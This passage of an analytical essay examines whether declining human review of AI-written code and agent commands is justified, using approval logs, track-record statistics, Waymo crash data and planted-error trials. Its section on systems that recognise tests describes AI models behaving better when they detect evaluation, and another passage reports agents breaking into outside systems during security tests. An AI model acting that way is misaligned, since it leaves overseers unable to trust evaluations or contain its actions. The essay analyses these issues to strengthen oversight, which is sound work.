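It also had no measure of code quality. It acknowledges that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved, but says the practical outcome is the same either way, because people approve more with less scrutiny. However, the number of faults that get through could differ greatly, and catching them is one of the main reasons for review. Habituation remains plausible, particularly since a third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests. But these logs give little reason to favor habituation over better code as the explanation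 for rising approval.

### A later sample in which review increased

Agarwal and colleagues found that people left a shrinking share of agents' merged changes unreviewed, which seems to contradict habituation. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12% in the 2,860 open-source projects they studied, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written changes. The median agent-written change took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. People seem to have merged much of the agents' work unchecked at first and later begun to treat it more like a colleague's.

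Both findings can be true. *Habituation at the Gate* covers January to July 2025, so it ends soon after the trend in Agarwal and colleagues' data begins. It also measures what reviewers decided, while Agarwal and colleagues measure whether anyone reviewed a change at all.

Reviewing a larger share of changes can raise the approval rate even if reviewers keep the same standards. Suppose a project receives 100 changes a month and reviews only the 50 hardest, approving 15 of them (30%) at the first attempt. It then starts reviewing 40 easier changes as well and approves 24 of those (60%) at the first attempt. The review rate rises from 50% to 90% and the first-attempt approval rate from 30% to 43%. Reviewers would probably also write fewer comments per review, because easy changes give them less to discuss.

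Agarwal and colleagues also found that people skipped reviewing some types of agent-written change much more often than others. In projects that merged some work without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agent-written changes to tests, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. This supports the defenders of selective review, although perceived risk may differ from real risk. A faulty test does no harm on the day it merges but may let faulty code through for years, and companies that replace human reading with machine checks depend on those tests.

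An overall trend can also change because the mix of work has changed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback or edits by a reviewer in 79% of them. People had visibly given feedback or made edits in 29 of 49 pull requests by Copilot (59%), but in only 1 of 167 by Codex (0.6%). If a project gets 80% of its agents' work from Codex and 20% from Copilot, and both keep these rates, about 12% of the work will show human involvement. If the proportions reverse, the figure rises to about 47%, with no change in how anyone treats either agent. Some of the difference between the agents may come from where people check the work, since a pull request doesn't show corrections that someone made before opening it.

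The choice of projects matters as much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests overall. In projects for which the study also had human-written pull requests, that share was 29% for the agents' and 35% for the human-written ones. People visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests in those projects and 31% of the human-written ones. Human involvement in agents' work therefore seems low overall largely because of the kinds of project that use agents most.

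### Who counts as a reviewer

The number of independent reviews depends on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged changes, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Its figures are averages across projects for the whole period, so the share with no human review is higher than the 12% at the end of the period.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
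|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-written changes that received an independent human review depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, a review by the person who invoked it is independent, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human-written changes. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share drops to 25.4%.

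Neither way of counting is always right. The person who invoked the agent didn't write the code, so they can notice mistakes that its author might miss, and they know what they asked for. But they are poorly placed to notice if they asked for the wrong thing. They may also want the task finished, and so review the code less strictly than a colleague who will have to maintain it. In a log, an instruction to the agent can look like participation in the review, so some people counted as reviewers may not have read the code at all.

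### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users are clicking "reflexively rather than reviewing each command". But Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which would be enough to produce a very high approval rate.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who rejects only the dangerous commands, approves 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who rejects nothing approves 100%. A reviewer who did as badly as Anthropic's paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would approve 99.986%. These approval rates differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Even a long run of approvals wouldn't show carelessness, because there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that 1,000 requests in a row contain no dangerous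 command.

The actual rejection rate of 3% is no more informative. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users reject about 30 requests for each dangerous one they see, so they must reject nearly all of them for other reasons. They may prefer a different command, for example, or want to stop and explain something. The approval rate is 97% whether a user rejects the dangerous command and 29 harmless ones, or rejects 30 harmless ones and approves the dangerous one.

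The approval rate also depends on which requests still reach people. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Suppose a user would reject 30 of 1,000 requests, then writes rules that approve 800 of the requests she would have accepted anyway. She still rejects the same 30, but out of 200, so her approval rate falls from 97% to 85% even though her judgment hasn't changed.

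Because such rules remove many routine requests, we might expect careful users to reject a fair share of the rest. Users still approve 97% of them, which gives Anthropic's reading some support. But the remaining requests may also be nearly all harmless, and Anthropic published the figure while making an automated replacement for these requests the default.

Users of the same product reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't click through everything. The difference between the two rejection rates could mean that people pay closer attention to plans, but it could also arise if they read both with equal care and plans needed changes more often.

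Reading plans carefully also can't fully replace reading commands. A user may sensibly approve a plan to clear out old test data, and the agent may then issue a command that deletes the live database. A user who has stopped reading commands won't catch this, however carefully they read the plan. Anthropic's figures show that experienced users let Claude act without approval more often but also interrupt it more. These figures likewise don't establish whether people intervene at the right moments.

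### Relying on the AI without trusting it

Approval and review rates can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, but the typical reviewer wrote no more reviews with comments than before. Those changes alone would have cut the share of pull requests with such a review from 39% to about 19% (39% × 1.5 / 3.1), close to the observed 21%.

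This rough calculation shows that a shortage of reviewers could explain the whole decline in reviews with comments, without any growth in trust or loss of skill. It doesn't show why reviewers wrote no more of these reviews than before. They may have lacked time or seen no need to write more.

Other records from the company make it less likely that reviewers trusted the AI more than they trusted their colleagues. After the company set its target, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers who particularly trusted the AI would probably have commented less and finished sooner, although the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed.

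The pressure is easier to see in waiting times. At the peak, the slowest tenth of changes that received a review with comments took at least about 114 hours from first commit to merging. In 2026 the figure was still around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before volume increased. Company-wide waiting times improved because more changes bypassed this kind of review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A company that does this relies on the AI's work whatever its reviewers think of it.

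To see whether poorly reviewed code needed more repairs, He and colleagues also looked at later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who wrote it with AI was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers thus seem to have been busier in general, without spending a noticeably larger share of their effort on fixes. The comparison is coarse because the data couldn't link a fix to the change that caused the problem, and it missed bugs that somebody else fixed.

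Developers' survey answers also suggest that they can rely on AI code more than they trust it. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on answers from 1,149 developers in October 2025, found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar, which sells tools for verifying code, calls this "a critical disconnect".

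The question wording makes the gap between distrusting AI code and checking it less dramatic. The 96% are all those who did not "completely agree" that they trusted the code, including people who somewhat agreed. The 48% are those who "completely agreed" that they always checked it. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* dropped the word "always" and reported that fewer than half of developers review AI code before committing it, which makes developers who occasionally skip review sound as if they never do it.

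At least 48% of developers neither fully trusted the code nor firmly claimed to check it every time, since 52% did not firmly claim to check and at most 4% fully trusted it. Some may have been behaving sensibly, because a person can doubt that code is always correct and still judge a low-risk change not worth checking. Others may have been avoiding the work. In the same survey, 38% said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it took less.

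Together, the survey and the company's logs make it plausible that people are relying more on AI work they don't fully trust. But the survey was taken only once, so it can't show that reliance has risen, and the logs don't record what reviewers believed. Nobody has followed the same people's trust and checking over time.

A more recent survey found similar caution about AI work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, respondents said their willingness to review an AI-written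 change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with good evidence and had a person who would take responsibility for it.

This is how selective review ought to work, but people may be describing how they would like to review rather than how they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. An ordinary review log would record each of those mistakes as an approval.

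## What a track record can and cannot establish

Review logs rarely show why review declined, so people who defend the decline often argue instead that the AI has done thousands of tasks and almost nothing has gone wrong. We can partly calculate how much this proves.

### What a run of clean outputs proves

Suppose an AI system has a chance *p* of failing on each output, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that *n* outputs in a row contain no failure is

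(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n clean outputs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean outputs, that bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3% or higher, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time.

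The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the errors, the chance that an output leads to a recorded error is p × d, and the clean run limits only that product. The limit on the failure rate itself is then

p < 3 / (n × d)

If code reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, finding no errors in 1,000 reviewed outputs would support only the claim that the AI's error rate is below about 2.2%. Finding none in 136 perfectly checked outputs would support the same claim. If reviewers caught only 0.3% of errors, the clean record would be compatible with every output being faulty. A team that has no idea what share of errors its reviewers catch therefore can't put a useful limit on the AI's error rate from clean reviews alone.

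The correction also applies when reviewers find a few errors. In the example with identical records, they found 8 in 2,000 outputs, which puts the rate of found errors below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The AI's error rate is then below about 0.9% if reviewers catch 80% of errors, but the upper limit rises to about 9% if they catch only 8%.

Repetitive work makes a track record weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose 1,000 outputs consist of 50 kinds of change, each repeated 20 times, and the AI gets each kind either always right or always wrong. The record then contains only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

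A fairly short record can still be enough when errors are cheap. When an error cost $2,000, the checking rule allowed review to stop if the chance of error was below 1.25%. A team whose reviewers catch 80% of errors can establish that the AI is below that threshold by reviewing 300 outputs and finding no errors. If an error costs $200,000, the same team needs to review 30,000 outputs and find none.

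### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and trains. Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, but did not apply this limit to software faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed why testing could not have demonstrated such a low failure rate for software.

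They start with an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without other evidence, 1,000 hours of testing without failure give only even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of testing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Other evidence, such as the developers' past successes, can justify starting with more confidence. But someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must have been nearly that confident before testing.

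Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because the most frequent faults tend to be fixed first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later safety standard, IEC 61508, also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

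Most AI work doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can establish more modest levels of reliability. They also point out that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. A company deciding whether to stop reviewing AI code can likewise ask whether the AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces. Showing this takes much less evidence than showing that the AI makes almost none.

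### Waymo's record

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
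|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Unlike an approval log, Waymo's crash record doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. Police, passengers and other drivers notice a crash that injures someone, and a federal order requires Waymo to report it. The record also includes the miles driven and a baseline for human drivers, and anyone can download the data.

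Setting the baseline required some judgment because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) described the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles, but Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper.

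*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher but there was little data. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

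By the rule of three, a company's cars need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that they have such crashes less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven about 19 times as far. For serious injuries on city streets, this is strong evidence that removing the human driver was safe.

### Outcomes known only for checked work

Companies seldom have a record like this for AI-written code. They often learn whether an output was correct only if somebody checked it, and people choose what to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and uses the example of bail, where we learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them.

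In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem at a company that wanted AI to help decide on small loans. Its records showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans that human officers approved, so the company could check whether the AI would have been right to refuse any of those loans. But when the AI would have approved an application that an officer had refused, there was no repayment to observe because no loan had been made.

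Suppose a team reviews 2,000 of an AI's 10,000 outputs, checks them perfectly and finds 10 errors. If we know nothing about how the team chose them, the other 8,000 could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything from 0.1% to 80.1%. The upper figure is implausible only because of what we know about the AI from outside the review record. If the team chose the 2,000 at random, the same 10 errors would put the overall rate at about 0.5%.

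*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which records can yield an exact estimate without random selection. First, among cases that look the same in the records, whether somebody checked a case must be unrelated to its outcome. An engineer who reviews a change because it "looked off" breaks this condition. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of being checked, which is not true if a team never reviews changes to tests.

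Reviewers' corrections can also make an AI look more reliable than it is. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch and fix 80% of its errors before release. Users then find faults in only 1% of outputs, a rate that reflects the work of both the AI and its reviewers. If a manager concludes that the AI alone is 99% reliable and ends review, the fault rate will rise from 1% to 5%.

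D'Amour discusses a partial solution by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If an organisation randomly gives AI advice on some cases and not on others, while people make all the decisions, it can measure how much the advice improves those decisions. For an AI that would decide alone, the same data give only an upper and a lower limit on its performance. A software company can go further than a court by releasing a random selection of low-risk changes without review and having people examine them afterwards. Many faults in unreviewed code also come to light eventually, whereas a loan that was never made has no repayment record.

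### When the model or the work changes

A track record describes the version of the AI that earned it. Waymo combines all its software releases in its main figures because each release alone has too few miles for a reliable comparison. Suppose a new release had injury crashes as often as human drivers do. After 5 million miles, it would have had about 19, compared with about 3 at Waymo's usual rate. Yet Waymo's combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.73 crashes per million miles.

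Success with earlier versions is some evidence that the next one will succeed, though weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer who knows nothing else should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, that is 11/12, or about an 8% chance that the eleventh release fails. They think even this is probably too optimistic, because it treats all projects as alike and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

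The work can also change while the model stays the same. For example, people may let an agent run for longer without input, as Anthropic's staff came to do with Claude. If each action had a 0.5% chance of being a mistake, about 5% of 10-action runs would contain one, compared with 10% of 21-action runs. An engineer who trusted Claude with the longer runs because of its record on the shorter ones would face about twice the error rate that record showed.

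Defenders of track records can fairly reply that new models are usually better, and that a company that discarded the record at each release would never rely on AI. A company can keep much of the record's value by testing each new version on old tasks with known answers and giving it a small share of real work first. If it also records results separately for each kind of task, it can recalculate the overall error rate when the mix of tasks changes. But these methods don't help with a kind of task the AI has never done.

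### Rare, severe failures

An agent can have a good average record and still pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose two agents are each wrong in 1% of their outputs, and a typical error costs $2,000. The second agent also destroys a customer database about once in 100,000 outputs, at a cost of $50 million. Errors cost the first agent's owner an average of $20 per output and the second's about $520. Yet the second agent has a 90% chance of completing its first 10,000 outputs without destroying a database, and until it destroys one, the two records look the same.

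Switches in the Bell telephone system in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The number of ordinary tasks those agents had completed correctly would have given little warning of these break-ins.

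Even Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers on deaths, so Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that they did better.

Reconstructing past disasters can help fill the gap. Waymo simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but these simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

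A company can also limit the damage an agent can do, so that it doesn't need proof that a disaster will never happen. If an agent has no access to the live database, nobody has to show that the agent would never delete it. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that took this approach. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 times it was needed, however good its record. Where they wanted a lower risk, they had to add separate safety mechanisms. If a software company keeps backups and restricts permissions, its worst errors are no longer so much worse than its typical ones, so the average error rate can guide its decisions about review.

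### Systems that can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Passing any number of these tests would have been little evidence of how much the cars polluted on ordinary roads. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system could acquire similar behaviour from training that rewards it for doing well on tests. Researchers have found that leading AI models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and that some models misbehave less when they recognise that they are being tested. This makes good test results weaker evidence that a model behaves well outside tests, though it doesn't show that the model behaves badly there.

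A model that recognises tests weakens a track record in much the same way as an inattentive reviewer. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 provide evidence about real use, and a clean record supports a failure rate below 3% instead of below 0.3%. If it recognises them all, the record provides no evidence about real use. Developers may not know how many tests the model recognised.

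An agent is less likely to recognise that it is being evaluated during ordinary work than during a test, which is a good reason to prefer records of that work to test scores. The records lose some of this advantage if the agent can tell which outputs people will check. A company can prevent this by choosing which outputs to check at random after the agent has finished. Tests of rare, dangerous situations are harder to replace. An agent may get a chance to steal a password or disable a monitor only a few times a year in normal work, so developers have to stage such situations, and these may be the easiest tests for the agent to recognise.

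### What happened to AI-written code after it merged

Researchers have begun to track AI-written code after projects accept it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 open-source pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 of them written by AI agents, and looked for reverts within 90 days of each merge.

| Author | Share reverted | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
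| Codex (OpenAI) | 6.1% | About half as often |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 10.5% | No clear difference |
| Cursor | 11.4% | No clear difference |
| People | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | No clear difference |
| Devin | 14.5% | More often |

The agents differed more from one another than they did as a group from people, so a company that switched from Codex to Devin couldn't safely use Codex's track record to decide how much to trust Devin. In a separate check, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6% of people's. But for Claude Code, the figure was 9.5%.

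The result for Codex is less impressive than it looks. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects in which agents also worked. Those projects contained 9,750 agent pull requests in total, but the comparison of reverts used 17,756 from Codex alone. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests must therefore have come from other projects, which had no human pull requests in the comparison and may revert changes less often.

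Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change. The data contained review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. If projects paid as little attention to Codex's changes after merging them, its revert rate could be low partly because nobody had found the faults. The method also searched for reverts by looking for messages about them in later changes to the same file, so it would miss a faulty change that someone quietly rewrote and could count a revert of a different change.

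Kraishan warns that people choose which agent to use for which task, and that the results may not apply to later versions of the agents. The data end in July 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models companies were using by late 2026.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 open-source projects that regularly used agents, with data up to May 2026. They recorded whether a later change modified or removed each line, and classified the purpose of that change. Overall, later changes modified or removed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same rate, and the difference in reverts was too uncertain to interpret. But later changes corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate, mostly to fix bugs. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

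A company that counted only reverts could therefore have missed the extra repairs. The increase in corrections could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 112%. A line changed during a bug fix wasn't necessarily faulty, and some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help. Still, the study gives little support to the claim that, by early 2026, projects could treat agents' code as safer than their own developers' work.

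Evidence on failures in live products is weaker. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Technology leaders rated AI-written code above human code at review, but a large majority of their organisations had suffered at least one production failure linked to AI code in the previous six months. That proves little unless we know how many changes each organisation made. If one change in 1,000 caused a failure, an organisation that made 10,000 changes would almost certainly have at least one failure.

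Xia and Miller also tested whether agents' code fared worse in projects that reviewed less. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, later changes replaced its agent-written lines about 6% faster relative to its human-written ones. We would expect this if review caught problems early, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The measure also includes changes of every kind, even improvements, so it doesn't show how many more faults got through without review.

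## Whether reviewers can still find errors

Planted errors, unlike review logs or a clean track record, can show what share of errors reviewers would catch. Anthropic ran a large trial using planted errors in 2026, and experiments in psychology, medicine and programming help explain its result.

### Anthropic's planted-command trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

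The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and approved the rest. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers blocked 6 of the 116 it let through.

With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. It's less clear whether people would behave the same way at work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that no command in a test environment could do real damage. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

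The trial also covered only one kind of error. A permission request interrupts someone doing something else, whereas a code reviewer opens a change to examine it. Code reviewers might do better than the testers for that reason, or worse because a subtle bug is harder to spot than an obviously destructive command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result.

The block rate could have fallen from 17% to 5% without any tester becoming less attentive. Suppose half the testers block 29% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, and the other half block 5%. Together they block 17%. If only the second half click fast enough to reach 50 requests, the rate after 50 requests is 5%. Anthropic could rule out this explanation by randomly choosing when each tester sees the dangerous command and making sure every tester reaches it.

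If individual testers did get worse, by far the most likely reason is that they became less attentive, since people don't forget what a destructive command does during a single session. But that wouldn't explain why testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving everything, or they may not have recognised the danger.

A second group, told to look out for a dangerous command, would have helped settle this. If that group had blocked 90%, we would know that the testers could recognise the danger but hadn't been looking for it. If it had blocked 30%, many testers probably lacked the knowledge. Even then, we couldn't tell whether they had lost any skill, because nobody had tested them before they began using AI.

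### Three reasons for missing an error

Reviewers can miss an error because they aren't paying attention, lack the skill to notice it, or can't understand the work. Their attention returns when they have enough time and know they need to look carefully, but they regain skill only with practice. If neither careful review nor practice helps, the work is probably too difficult for them to judge.

Suppose a company tests a team three times, each time with 100 new planted errors of similar difficulty.

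| Conditions | Errors found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Routine review | 20 |
| Plenty of time, and a warning that the work contains errors | 65 |
| The same, after two months of doing the work by hand | 80 |

The team missed 80 errors in routine review. It missed about 45 of them for lack of attention or time and about 15 for lack of practice, and it seems unable to find the other 20. Its evaluative capacity before the two months of practice was 65%, far higher than its routine detection rate.

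Another team might also find 20 errors in routine review, but only 22 after a warning and 75 after practice. The first team needs a lighter workload or a better reason to concentrate, and the second needs to start writing code again. A manager who saw only that both teams caught 20% of errors couldn't tell which remedy each team needed.

The test also has to include sound work, because people who know there are errors to find will reject more of everything. The number left at the end is only an estimate of what the team can't understand, because longer practice or better tools might reduce it further.

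### Rare errors and wandering attention

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in visual searches in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are also prone to the effect, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

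A better AI makes errors rarer, so we should expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of them even if they've lost no skill. The total number of missed errors can still fall. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 80%. In 10,000 outputs, they would miss 40 errors instead of 100. But if a new version brings the error rate back to 5% and reviewers are slow to adjust, they could still miss 80% of errors, which would be 400 in 10,000 outputs.

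Part of the low-prevalence effect may come from boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. However, people may not report their own thoughts accurately, and earlier eye-tracking studies found that searchers sometimes look straight at a rare target and dismiss it.

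Asking people to slow down may not be enough to fix this. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven approaches. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms.

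Becker and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They gave 102 students 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 searches with feedback, at least half of which contained a target. The students then found more targets in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when people had to look for two letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added searches. If this applies to code, planting simple bugs will do little to help reviewers find security holes.

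Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency mattered more than its reward. This gives some support to Yin and colleagues' proposal to pay reviewers for the planted errors they catch.

If a company plants errors as rarely as real ones occur, even skilled reviewers will miss many of them, and the company may wrongly conclude that they have lost their skill. Rare, unannounced errors are the right way to measure how often reviewers catch errors in routine work. To measure whether reviewers can still find errors when they look for them, the company should plant many and tell reviewers that they are there. The effect of rarity may differ in size between code review and searching for a letter, because a code reviewer can run the program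 or come back to it the next day.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines a patient's colon with a camera. One aim is to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The tool was active only on some days.

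*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

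This figure, called the adenoma detection rate, equals the share of patients who have an adenoma times the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. It doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors detect, because nobody knows how many they missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the share of those patients in whom doctors found one fell from 71% to 56%. But the detection rate would have fallen by the same amount if that share had stayed at 71% and the share of patients with an adenoma had dropped from 40% to about 32%. Similarly, when reviewers find fewer errors in AI work, their records don't show whether the work has improved or the reviewers have become worse at finding errors.

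The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have influenced the findings. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can greatly affect how many growths they find.

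In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. They had found them in 28.4% without it in the first period, although the adjusted difference could be due to chance. AI raises this figure in most trials, so something else, such as healthier patients or more hurried examinations, may have lowered it whether or not the AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy without AI hardly changed (0.062 in the first period and 0.063 in the second), so there is no sign that doctors began to miss more of the most dangerous growths.

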